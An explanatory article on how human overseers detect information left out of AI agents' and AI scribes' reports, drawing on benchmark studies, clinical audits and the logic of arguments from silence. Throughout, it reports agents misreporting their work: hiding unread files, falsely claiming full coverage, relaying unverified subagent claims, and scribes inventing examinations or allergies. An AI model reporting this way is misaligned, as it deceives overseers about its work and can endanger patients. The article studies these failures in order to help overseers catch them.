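# How human overseers detect information omitted from AI systems' reports

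## What counts as an omission in a report

AI systems now do much of their work unwatched. A software developer gives a task to a coding agent (a program built on a language model that edits files and runs commands by itself), steps away, and comes back to a message describing what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, describe this as an ordinary way of working. Clinics use AI scribes, which draft the note of a consultation from its recording or transcript, and hospitals use language models to condense patients' charts. In each case, the overseer is the person who must accept, question or reject the result without having seen everything. The source record is the material that the report covers and that the overseer could check it against, such as a transcript, a set of files or a log of the agent's actions.

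An omission is something that a report should have contained, given its purpose, but does not. The term applies whether the agent forgot the information or concealed it, because the report looks the same either way. Most overseers do not check every point against the source record. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action an agent takes, so its report often becomes the primary account of what has changed. An omission is harder to notice in that account than a false statement, because there is no sentence for the reader to doubt.

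Suppose an overseer asks an agent to review the 40 files of a payment service for security faults before a release. The agent opens 27 of them. Its report describes two faults, in two different files, and does not mention the 13 files it never opened. Every sentence in the report is true. This example is invented, but Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents similar file reviews in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. In one security audit, the agent opened 75 of 100 files and described the scope of its work at some length, but did not mention the other 25.

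Coverage is the share of the relevant material that the reporter examined, here 27 of 40 files, or 67.5%. The figure depends on what counts as examining a file. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as examined once the agent had received one line unique to that file. Under that lenient rule, one agent covered all 240 files of mathematical proofs while reading 57% of their lines.

### The purpose of the report sets the standard

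Every summary leaves things out, so a detail's absence is not enough to make it an omission. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, used a language model to compare 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes with the summaries that clinicians had written of the same admissions. Of these sentences, 63.5% (1.8 million) supported no claim in the corresponding summary, but readers would not want all of them added.

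Agents' reports have the same problem. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich define omission as the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to, and they find a share of about 0.9 across thousands of real coding sessions. The share was no different in sessions that later needed human correction. Such a count usefully measures how much an agent compresses, but it does not identify the reports that leave their readers worse off.

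Whether missing information counts as an omission depends on how the reader will use the text. In *Dont ignore omissions!*, a post on evaluating computer-generated language, Reiter asks which key content a text needs to fulfil its communicative goal, and adds that including unimportant data may make the text less useful. Accountants use a similar test. The International Accounting Standards Board treats information as material if "omitting, misstating or obscuring it" could reasonably be expected to influence investors' and creditors' decisions.

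Lin and colleagues turn the idea into a formula. For a source record $S$, made up of sentences $s$, and an AI-written summary $\hat{B}$, the candidate omissions are

$$\mathcal{O}(\hat{B}) = \operatorname{TopK}(S; f_{\text{sal}}) \cap \{s \in S : f_{\text{cov}}(s,\hat{B}) = 0\}$$

Here $f_{\text{sal}}$ is salience, the estimated probability that a clinician would include the sentence's content in the summary. TopK keeps the K most salient sentences (100 in the experiments), and $f_{\text{cov}} = 0$ means the content is absent from the summary. A checker can test the second condition by reading the summary, but the first requires knowledge from outside it. This is why Lin and colleagues consider omissions harder to detect than invented content, since there is no fixed set of claims to verify. They learn salience from what clinicians wrote in the past, so a fact that clinicians habitually forget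 would be given low salience and its omission would go undetected.

A short consultation note illustrates the purpose test. A patient telephones about a chest infection and mentions that he waited twenty minutes for someone to answer, and later that penicillin once gave him hives and swollen lips. The AI scribe's five-line note contains neither fact. Leaving out the wait is good editing, because a concise note can legitimately leave out facts from the transcript, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. But the missing allergy is an omission, because the next doctor to open the note may prescribe amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. Clinical guidance for the health service in England supports this judgement. In its drug allergy guideline, NICE tells staff to document allergy status in the medical record and include it in all GP referral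 and hospital discharge letters. The allergy would not belong in a letter to the patient's employer about sick leave.

Vague wording is harder to classify. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts "antibiotic given" as an omission where the source specifies ceftriaxone, 1 g every 24 hours. The same wording would pass on Lin and colleagues' scale, because they flag a source sentence only when it supports nothing in the summary. Neither rule suits every reader, since a nurse preparing the next dose needs to know the drug and the amount, but someone booking the follow-up appointment does not.

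Judgements of importance also vary widely without a written standard. Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same clinical details, and their agreement was 0.177 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two graders working from a written rubric reached 0.662, though that comparison also involved a different pair of models and different details. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of three commercial scribes, kept the reviewing model and the evidence fixed and changed only the review instruction. The share of candidate errors that the reviewer upheld went from 9.3% to 79.0%. An overseer can therefore make a much stronger case that something is missing if the request already set out what the report had to contain.

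### Commission, slanted wording and defects in the work

A commission is content that is false, altered or invented. In the census by Fox and colleagues, two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations, where no such examination is possible. On one of these calls, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, yet the scribe's note included an examination section describing the rash.

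In the file review, the sentence "I read all 40 files" would be both a commission and an overclaim, which is a report of work that the system's own record shows it did not do. To separate overclaims from omissions, Smyth and colleagues look only at incomplete reviews. They label a run an admission if the agent discloses the gap, an omission if it doesn't mention the gap, and an overclaim if it explicitly claims to have read everything. The label doesn't depend on whether the agent found the right faults.

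Some measures combine different kinds of omission, so it helps to check what their totals include before relying on them. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) groups trials in which an agent damaged a database and then reported that nothing had changed, named no changed object, or produced no report. Of the 172 trials in that group, 123 had no report. An overseer will notice a missing report immediately and can check a denial against the database. A report that doesn't name the damaged table is harder to detect, because the overseer has a report in hand and no denial to check.

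Slanted wording, which uses true statements to invite a false conclusion, falls between omission and commission. In a release check by Smyth and colleagues, an agent wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules". This was true, but the agent had opened only 136 of them, and compiling a module does not show the agent its contents. American securities law makes a similar distinction. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court separated a "pure omission" from a half-truth and held that a failure to disclose cannot support a private suit under one anti-fraud rule unless it makes a statement misleading. Justice Sotomayor's example, which SCOTUSblog quotes, compares a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them that he had dessert.

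A court needs to distinguish slanted wording from silence because liability depends on it. An overseer needs the missing fact in both cases, so slanted wording still involves an omission, but it also gives the overseer a phrase to question, such as why the agent wrote "compiled" instead of "read". The two can be hard to tell apart. Smyth and colleagues had their AI judge re-label each of 774 incomplete reviews eight times, and its labels were inconsistent for 69 of them. In 43 of those, the labels differed on whether the agent had claimed full coverage or merely failed to disclose the gap.

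Flaws in an agent's work are separate from flaws in its report. Yang and colleagues note that an agent can report an unfinished task accurately or successful work inaccurately. If an agent reviews 27 files and leaves 13 unopened, its review is incomplete, but its report is accurate if it lists the 13 files, and the overseer can then decide what to do about them.

Faults that the agent overlooked in files it did open are harder to classify, because whether they count as omissions depends on which source record the report is compared with. The report omits nothing from the agent's log of findings, since the agent never found the fault, but it lacks a fault in the files that a security review is meant to report. Comparing the report with the log therefore can't reveal this kind of gap, so someone has to examine the files again.

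### Four states of an item, and four causes of a blank

Any single item in the file review can stand in one of four states.

| State of the item | Wording in the report | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Reported abnormal | "The refund code never checks who is making the request." | Order a fix, or dispute the finding |
| Reported normal | "I searched the login code for stored passwords and found none." | Rely on the statement, or test it |
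| Reported as not checked | "I did not open these 13 files." | Send the agent back, or accept the risk |
| Blank | None | Nothing, until someone notices |

The sentence about stored passwords is an explicit negative, a statement that the reporter looked for something and did not find it. If it is false, it is a commission rather than an omission, and the overseer has a definite claim to test.

Medical records can distinguish the first three states. NICE tells staff to record one of three entries for allergy status: "drug allergy", "none known" or "unable to ascertain". An empty field is none of these. SMART Health IT's *How does FHIR express uncertainty and negation?* explains that in FHIR, a standard format for health records, an empty list can carry a code giving the reason it is empty. This distinguishes a patient with no known allergies from one whom nobody asked. Agents can do something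 similar in plain words. In the Smyth and colleagues study, one agent that had read 74 of 240 proofs line by line named the main group of unread ones and called it "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

A blank is a point that the report does not address. In the invented review, two files have a reported fault and the other 38 are blank. The agent opened 25 of those 38 and never opened the other 13, but a reader can't tell the two groups apart. Two more sentences in the report would fix this. One would name the 13 unopened files, which would move them to "not checked". The second would state what the agent looked for in the other 25, which would turn those blanks into explicit negatives.

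A blank next to any one of those files has at least four possible causes: the file had no problem, nobody checked it, the agent read the faulty line but didn't recognise the problem, or the agent recognised the problem but didn't report it. Readers tend to assume that the file had no problem.

Omissions in real runs can have more troubling causes, sometimes several at once. In the release check with the "compiled" modules, the agent missed a fault in how account statements calculate a running balance, and it never opened the file containing that fault. In the security audit that covered 75 of 100 files, the agent read in full all four files where researchers had planted defects, but reported only two of the four defects. It left out password-reset links in a log and a never-expiring link to customer statements. The record of what the agent read shows that it had opened the files containing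 both, but cannot by itself show whether it failed to recognise the defects or decided not to mention them.

These causes need different remedies. If the agent did not read the relevant files, the remedy is to read them. A fault that the agent read but did not recognise needs a more capable reviewer, and one that it recognised but withheld may still appear in its working notes. Across the whole study, agents reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it and 1.8% of the time when they had not. The first thing to establish about a blank is therefore whether the agent read all the evidence, though agents that did so still left about one defect in six unreported.

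### The four steps of detection

To catch the omission in the file review, the overseer must do four things. She must expect the item, since she has no reason to look for an account of all 40 files if she doesn't know the service has that many. She must notice that it is missing, which requires comparing the report with the list of files as well as reading about the two faults. She must ask about the gap, or she will approve the release with the same 13 files unread. Finally, she must verify the answer, because if the agent falsely replies that it covered everything and she believes it, an overclaim has replaced the omission.

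Yang and colleagues describe a case that shows how much the last two steps can achieve. A user asked a coding agent to repair a program that kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent re-examined its routine only when the user challenged it, and found that the code discarded every database instruction because each block began with a comment. The fault in that report was a false claim, and the error messages took the place of the first two steps, since the user could hardly avoid noticing that something was wrong. Thirteen unopened files produce no error message when the report arrives, so the overseer has to work out what the report should contain from what she already knows about the task, and then notice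 the gap unprompted.

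## How often AI reports leave things out

Researchers have counted omissions in file reviews by coding agents and in clinical notes drafted by AI scribes. The file reviews described above come from OverclaimBench, a set of tests that Smyth and colleagues built. In 213 of its 1,140 runs (18.7%), the agent left files unopened and did not disclose the gap in its report. In another 409 runs (35.9%), the agent falsely claimed to have covered everything. Two audits of clinical notes found an omission in 18% and 15.4% of the notes. The closeness of these two rates to the 18.7% figure is a coincidence, since an unopened file and a missing symptom are different things, and each figure depends on who checked and how strictly.

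There is not much research on how often AI reports leave things out. Reiter searched the papers of ACL 2025, a large conference on language technology, and found 96 hits for "hallucination" (invented content) and none for "omission".

### Coding agents that review files

OverclaimBench has five tasks, each ending in a one-page brief. Three concern code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of a cloud infrastructure configuration, and a decision on whether to release a payments service. The other two concern documents: 240 mathematical proofs to vet before sign-off, and 519 files from a software team's backlog to turn into a work plan. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. The largest collection of files fills 76% of the smallest window among the proprietary models tested, so agents using these models did not skip files for lack of room.

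Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Eight were proprietary and ran in their developers' own command-line tools. The other four were open-weight (anyone can download their parameters) and ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, so the total was 1,140 runs instead of 1,200. A program calculated coverage from the log of each agent's tool calls, so this part of the measurement did not rely on the agent's own account.

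Agents touched every file in 366 runs (32.1%). In their reports on the 774 incomplete runs, they admitted the gap in 152 (19.6%), left it undisclosed in 213 (27.5%), and falsely claimed full coverage in 409 (52.8%). The last three columns of the table are shares of each model's incomplete runs.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left it undisclosed | Falsely claimed full coverage |
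|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43.0% | 17.5% | 8.8% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41.0% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.0% | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.0% | 33.3% | 8.3% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33.0% | 14.9% | 22.4% | 62.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.0% | 17.3% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
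| GPT-5.6-luna | 22.0% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18.0% | 9.8% | 56.1% | 34.1% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18.0% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0.0% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |

The models differ most in how they mislead. In its incomplete runs, Claude Opus 5 always either admitted the gap or falsely claimed that there was none. Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim but left the gap undisclosed in about two thirds of its incomplete runs, so an overseer would often have no claim to test. Every model misled in most of its incomplete runs, whether by silence or by false claim, with rates ranging from 59.0% for Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

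When an agent falsely claims to have read everything, an overseer can't assume that it skipped only a few files. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported having read all 240 in full. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it.

Agents that left gaps in their reviews missed more defects. Each task included one to four planted defects, and Smyth and colleagues checked every report for every defect in its task. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Agents that left a gap undisclosed missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times the rate for complete reviews. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most, 76.8%, but their readers at least knew that the review was partial. These figures pool all five tasks, so they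 are also affected by differences in task difficulty. For example, admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were harder to find.

#### Delegating the reading to subagents

Some agents can hand part of a job to subagents, separate AI workers that report back to the main agent. To test whether this helps, Smyth and colleagues did another 1,200 runs with six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, requiring subagents in half of the runs and prohibiting them in the other half. With subagents, average file coverage rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%.

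With delegation, incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195 out of 600, so the number of misleading reports also fell, from 276 to 183. But the misleading share of incomplete reviews rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The whole decrease in misleading reports came from false claims of full coverage, which dropped from 207 to 98. Reports that left the gap undisclosed rose from 69 to 85, an increase small enough to be chance.

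One possible reason is that the main agent does not know what its subagents skipped. Smyth and colleagues quote the system card (the safety document that a developer publishes with a model) for Opus 5, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". The experiment did not test this explanation.

#### What the OverclaimBench rates can support

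A file counted as touched if a run read at least one line of it, so the rates understate how much went unread. Only 19.3% of runs read every unique line, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file read less than half of the lines.

Claude Opus 4.8, a language model from the same developer as three of the twelve models tested, judged the wording of the reports. When Smyth and colleagues repeated its judgements, the misleading share changed by less than one percentage point, which suggests that the judge is consistent but doesn't show that it is right. The split between silence and false claims is less firm, as the inconsistent labels described earlier show.

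The prompts also asked agents to report how they had scoped their review, so every undisclosed gap was a failure to answer a direct request. Without that request, agents would probably leave gaps unmentioned more often and make fewer false claims, but the study did not test this.

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding. They used large collections with scattered evidence, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They caution against applying the rates to agents' work in general, so an overseer who asks for a change to one file should not expect a misleading report half the time.

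#### Figures from ordinary use

Developers have begun to measure this behaviour themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" in its GPT-5.6 card among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work. OpenAI also says in that card that GPT-5.6 tends more than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. The news outlet Transformer, in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, quotes OpenAI as saying that rates of misaligned behaviour are higher than in previous deployments but remain low in absolute terms. The highest rate in OpenAI's chart is 0.00251, or about a quarter of one percent of real coding tasks from its employees.

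OpenAI's figure is far below the 54.6% of OverclaimBench runs that ended in a misleading report, but it covers everyday coding tasks, many of which an agent may finish. OverclaimBench consists of long reviews that agents usually left incomplete. OpenAI's rate could therefore be low across all tasks and still be high among the unfinished ones.

The measured rate of omissions also depends on how they are defined. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* tests whether a user who read only the agent's prose would form an inaccurate picture when the agent had accurate information. This test covers cases where the agent's summary claims success but leaves out errors that appear in its tool output. A measure that looked only for false statements about finished work could miss some of these cases.

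Users' complaints are not a reliable measure of how often AI reports leave things out. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and identified 4,367 that described a failure of delegated work, a category that includes falsely claiming to have completed an action. They do not treat this as a rate, because people tend to post about striking failures and may leave out subtle ones. Users also can't post about omissions they never noticed.

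### AI-drafted clinical notes

*Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) tested two commercial AI scribes on 11 scripts adapted from real consultations. Medical residents read the physician's part aloud, then looked for errors in the 44 draft clinical notes. They found 127 errors in 31 of the notes, and 88 of the errors (69%) were omissions. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. The notes averaged two omissions each, but the study does not report how many had at least one.

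Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports on a pilot in University of California, Davis, clinics in July and August 2024. Physicians rated 356 draft notes from their own visits and found omissions in 64 (18%) and invented content in 11.5%. They considered most of the omissions mild, such as a missing supplement, but seven posed a risk of serious harm if uncorrected. Examples of serious errors include a note that left out a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, and another that left out a CT scan the clinician had discussed.

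For their census, Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three AI scribes, which produced 565 notes. Of the notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure of any kind, and 15.4% had at least one omission. In one case, the clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but left out the diagnosis.

#### Why the audits disagree

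Much of the difference comes from who judged the notes. The Davis physicians had volunteered to use the scribe and typically rated a note about four hours after the visit, so they could not count a detail as missing if they had forgotten it themselves. In the census, two language models were instructed to reject every proposed error they could defensibly reject, and a third settled their disagreements. Relaxing that instruction raised the share of notes with a failure from 27.8% to 96.5% in a sample of 115 notes. Fox and colleagues also cite a developer's study in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

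Which omissions judges can find also depends on the record they use. The residents had just read the script aloud, the Davis physicians relied on memory, and the models in the census had the full transcript. A physician who remembers a rash that she saw but did not mention can mark it as missing from the note, but a judge who has only the transcript cannot know about it.

The audits also define omissions differently. Biro's team counted "key information" that the scribe left out. Taylor's team asked whether the draft lacked anything the physician would have included without the AI. The census did not count a fact as missing if it appeared anywhere in the note, even under the wrong heading. When Fox and colleagues examined 40 proposed omissions that their panel had rejected, they found that 10 had been rejected under this rule. The panel upheld 6.1% of proposed omissions but 24.6% of proposed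 fabrications, because it is easier to determine whether a statement appears in the transcript than whether a note needed a missing fact.

Omissions were 23.1% of the errors in the census and between 54% and 83% in Biro's audit, but an overseer choosing a product can't conclude from this that the newer scribes leave out less. The share of *notes* with an omission is a better comparison, and there the census (15.4%) and the Davis pilot (18%) are close. Fox and colleagues call these two results consistent but don't treat them as confirmation, since the methods have little else in common. The choice of consultations also has a large effect. Across the four sources in the census, the share of notes with any failure ranged from 13.5% to 43.4%.

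None of the three audits compared the scribes with clinicians writing their own notes for the same consultations, so they cannot show whether AI drafts omit more. Clinicians also omit things. For their companion study, Fox and colleagues had language models check 98 clinician-written notes against transcripts, and the models found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the 53 notes from British consultations, missing facts made up 56% of discrepancies. Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools, which gives them an interest in showing that notes need checking, although they have published their prompts and findings.

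### Why information goes missing

Unfinished work is the best-supported cause of omissions. In the delegation experiment, Smyth and colleagues changed only the instruction about subagents, and agents then read more of the material and reported more of the defects. This is good evidence that unread files lead to missing findings, though subagents may also have helped by giving each part closer attention. Unfinished work does not explain why agents fail to mention the files they skipped.

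Missing input is another cause with experimental support, at least for scribes. If a patient holds up a box of tablets and says "one of these at night", an audio-only scribe gets the dose but not the name of the drug. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Menz and others that simulated conversations about patients' medication. Adding video removed almost all the omissions that occurred with audio alone. Missing input can also lead a scribe to add unsupported information, an error called a commission. In one chest-pain consultation in the census, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded a definite aspirin allergy. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

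There is little direct evidence on how often compression removes something important from a report, though it seems an obvious cause of omissions. All 53 census findings in the dropped-diagnosis group came from one product and occurred in both of its note templates, which suggests that the product's format is responsible. Its detailed template had almost the same failure rate as its short one (0.447 and 0.461 failures per note), but those rates cover errors of every kind. A longer note has more room for invented content, which could offset a drop in omissions, so the comparison doesn't rule out compression.

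An agent can also read a defect and not report it. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs that approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form, so it had no error to report. They suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it from memory instead of checking the proof as written. They present this as an interpretation, and other failures, such as losing track of a finding before writing the report, would also leave the defect out.

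Training may lead agents to omit information by rewarding apparent success, but this is still a conjecture. Developers train models partly by scoring their work and reinforcing whatever scores well. If the grader sees only a convincing final report, an agent that admits to skipping 13 files may score lower than one that implies it read them all, and training would then discourage disclosure. Theoretical work supports part of this explanation by showing that feedback from evaluators who see only some of the work can inflate their impression of success. Smyth and colleagues also suggest an alternative, that the training tasks were so easy that agents always did the work they reported. Training would then never have distinguished finishing a task from claiming to have finished it, and the difference would appear only on longer jobs.

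Some evidence comes from related behaviour. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. *Why do models task game*, a study of models that pursue a good score at the expense of the task's intent, found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's tendency to do this depended on what it believed about oversight, the grader's ability and credit for partial success. Neither finding concerns information left out of a report.

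OpenAI says it reduced o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs. This could mean that the training did not carry over to long file reviews, or that grading was never the main cause of misleading reports. We can't distinguish these explanations from the benchmark results without comparing versions of the same model trained on different rewards.

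## Why a blank is read as normal

In the invented file review, the overseer has a report of two faults and nothing on the other 38 files. She approves the release. If someone asked her why, she might answer that the agent would have told her about anything else that was wrong. For any one of the 38 files, her reasoning runs like this:

1. If the file had a problem, the agent would have looked at the relevant lines.
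2. Having looked, it would have recognised the problem.
3. Having recognised the problem, it would have put it in the report.
4. The report contains nothing about this file.
5. So the file has no problem.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who accepts the first three premises and observes the fourth must accept the conclusion. People reason this way every day and are usually right. *Inference from absence* (Wallach, 2019) gives the examples of someone who sees no car in the parking lot and concludes that its owner is elsewhere, and someone who finds the grass dry in the morning and concludes that it didn't rain overnight. But the first three premises are about the agent's conduct, and the overseer supplies them herself, because a blank doesn't support any of them.

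### Where the premises come from

One source of this reading is ordinary conversation. The philosopher Paul Grice argued in "Logic and Conversation" (1975) that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating with them, which includes giving as much information as the exchange needs. If you ask a colleague what she found in the refund code and she answers "a missing permission check", you assume she did not also find a stored password, because a helpful colleague would have mentioned it.

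The same habit can lead readers to take silence as bad news. Gurney, Loewenstein and Chater (2024), in *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, discuss the sentence "no rats were seen in the kitchen on three days last week". Listeners typically infer that there were rats on at least some of the other days, because a speaker whose kitchen had been free of rats all week would have had no reason to mention only three days. If the agent had written that it found nothing wrong in 25 named files, a careful reader would wonder about the remaining 13 for the same reason. The actual report lists only two faults, and it would read the same if the agent had studied all 40 files and found no others.

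Grice's account explains why the overseer reads a blank as normal, but it gives her no evidence that she is right to. The account assumes a well-informed speaker. An agent that never opened a file is not well informed about it, yet its report can be identical to that of an agent that opened the file and found nothing unusual.

A second reason is that people are used to being well informed. Sanford Goldberg, another philosopher, examined the thought "If that were true I would have heard about it by now" in a 2011 essay of that title. Most of us would use this reasoning to dismiss a stranger's claim that a head of state died last week. In *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, Levy (2026) draws on an earlier book of Goldberg's to explain when the reasoning is reasonable. Informants must reliably and quickly discover facts of that kind and report them, and their reports must reach the person doing the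 reasoning.

These conditions hold only for big news. Levy's examples of small news are claims that the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini took place around 2500 BCE, centuries earlier than the accepted date, and that the official estimate of the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide is off by a few hundredths of a degree. Either could be true without a layperson having heard, because the media would be unlikely to report such a change in expert opinion. Similarly, the overseer would certainly hear if the payment service crashed, but she might not hear about a missing permission check in one file.

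Levy also points out that these conditions are facts about the world, not about the reasoner's state of mind. Two overseers can think "it would have told me" with equal confidence when only one of them has an agent that would have. Neither can find out which one she is by examining her own reasoning.

Historians have studied the inference more closely, because they often want to know what an ancient author's silence about an event implies. Timothy McGrew's "The Argument from Silence" (2014) breaks the problem into three questions, which Milstead explains in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*. They are how likely the author was to notice the event if it happened, how likely he was to record it if he noticed it, and how likely the record was to survive and be known to historians if he made one. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the approximate chance that we would have a mention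 of the event if it happened.

Multiplying the three chances together makes silence much weaker evidence. A historian might start out undecided, at 50%, on whether the event took place. If each chance is 0.9, the silence raises her confidence that it did not happen to 79%. If each is 0.67, her confidence rises to less than 60%, even though each step alone was more likely than not to succeed.

Silence is weaker evidence when information has to pass through a longer chain of reporters. Milstead's main case is a Victorian critic, Walter Cassels, who argued that the second-century bishop Papias did not know the Gospels of Luke and John. Papias's own work is lost, so Cassels relied on the later historian Eusebius, who had access to it and does not report any mention of those Gospels. This case requires multiplying six probabilities, three for each writer. If each is 0.6, the silence should barely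 change the view of an undecided historian. An agent that summarises the work of subagents creates a similar chain. The subagent has to look, recognise the problem and report it, and the main agent has to take in that report and pass it on. If each of those five steps succeeds nine times in ten, a problem has only a 59% chance of reaching the overseer.

McGrew's question about survival also shows that the overseer left a premise off her list. Even if the agent did everything right, its message has to reach her.

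### How much a blank is worth

The strength of the inference depends on two numbers. Let $p$ be the chance, before the report arrives, that a given file has a problem. Let $m$ be the chance that the report would mention the problem if there were one, so that $m$ combines looking, recognising, reporting and delivery. Assume for now that a clean file never gets a mention. Then

$$P(\text{problem} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)}$$

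If $p$ = 10%, 100 out of 1,000 files have a problem. When $m$ = 95%, the reports mention 95 of the problems and miss 5. That leaves 905 blank files, of which 5, or about 0.6%, have a problem. When $m$ = 50%, 950 files are blank and 50 of them, or about 5.3%, have a problem. When $m$ = 0, all 1,000 files are blank and the chance of a problem is still 10%, which is what the overseer believed before she read anything.

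The study by Smyth and colleagues allows a rough estimate of $m$ for a real agent. The table below applies the reporting rates given earlier (83.2% for defects whose evidence the agent had read in full and 1.8% for all others) to the invented review, with $p$ = 10%. The middle row assumes that the agent read the 27 opened files in full and that a fault is equally likely to be in any of the 40 files.

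| What the overseer knows about a blank file | Chance that the report would mention a problem ($m$) | Chance of a problem after the blank |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read all of it | 83.2% | 1.8% |
| The agent read 27 of the 40 files, but she doesn't know which | 56.8% | 4.6% |
| The agent never opened it | 1.8% | 9.8% |

These figures are only illustrative, since the rates come from demanding tasks in which researchers had planted defects, often across several files. But the differences between the rows are large. A blank looks the same in the report whether or not the agent opened the file, though it is fairly good evidence that the file has no defects if the agent read it and almost no evidence if the agent didn't.

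The chance of a problem in a single file can also mislead when there are many files. Each of the 13 unopened files has a 9.8% chance of containing a problem, so if problems occur independently, there is about a 74% chance that at least one file has one. With $m$ = 95% for every file, that chance would be about 7%. An overseer who judges each of the 13 files "probably fine" is right each time but may still approve a release that contains a problem.

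Low values of $p$ can mislead an overseer in a different way. Suppose only 1% of files have a problem and the agent mentions none of them. An overseer who treats every blank as normal will be right 99% of the time, which will feel like evidence that the agent is reliable. But she is right only because problems are rare, and she would be right just as often without the reports. I expect overseers often become confident in blanks this way, though this is an inference from the arithmetic, not a finding.

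Archaeologists have a good sense of how $m$ varies with the search. They routinely conclude that nobody lived at a site in a given period because a dig found nothing from that period, and Wallach defends the practice with a formula close to the one above. He measures the strength of the evidence as the probability of an empty result if the site was uninhabited, divided by its probability if the site was inhabited. Suppose a systematic excavation has an 80% chance of finding traces of habitation if they exist, and an uninhabited site has a 10% chance of containing stray objects from the period. An empty result is then 4.6 times as likely at an uninhabited site. If people only walk across the surface and look, and have a 20% chance of detecting traces, the ratio is only about 1.2.

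An agent's search of 40 files for the word "password" is closer to the walking survey. If its report doesn't mention stored passwords, that may be good evidence that the files contain none, but the same report is very weak evidence about missing permission checks. To judge a blank, the overseer therefore needs to know how the agent searched as well as which files it opened.

### Silence in OverclaimBench

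The formula can also be checked against real counts by treating an incomplete review as the "problem" and an admission of the gap as the "mention". In OverclaimBench, 774 of the 1,140 reviews were incomplete, so $p$ = 67.9%. Agents admitted the gap in 152 of those 774, so $m$ = 19.6%.

The remaining 988 reports mentioned no gap. Only 366 of them (37%) came from complete reviews, while 32.1% of all runs were complete. An overseer who saw no mention of a gap could therefore raise her estimate that the review was complete by about five percentage points. If she took the lack of a mention to mean that the agent had covered everything, she would have been wrong in 63% of cases.

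How much an overseer can infer from a missing admission depends on the model, so once they have learned to do this with one model, they can't apply the skill to another. Claude Opus 5 admitted 41% of its gaps, and its share of complete reviews rises from 39% among all runs to 52% among those with no admission. GPT-5.6-luna admitted only 3 of its 78 gaps, so its share rises only from 22% to 22.7%.

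However, 409 of these 988 reports falsely claimed full coverage, so they were not blanks. The counts don't show how many reports on the 366 complete reviews stated full coverage and how many left it open, so they can't be used to calculate the value of a pure blank. They do show that the third premise, that the agent would have said so, was false about four times in five, even though the prompts had asked about the scope of the review.

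### The same rule in databases, scores and alarms

Engineers have also built this way of reading blanks into systems. Raymond Reiter's "On Closed World Data Bases" (1978) describes the closed-world assumption, which treats a statement as false if the database neither contains nor implies it. For example, if a search of an airline's timetable for a direct flight from Geneva to Lagos returns no rows, the traveller concludes that the airline doesn't have one.

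The closed-world rule is safe for the timetable because someone has promised to enter every flight. Without that promise, an empty search should be read as "unknown". An overseer who approves 38 unmentioned files is applying the rule to a document whose author never promised to list everything.

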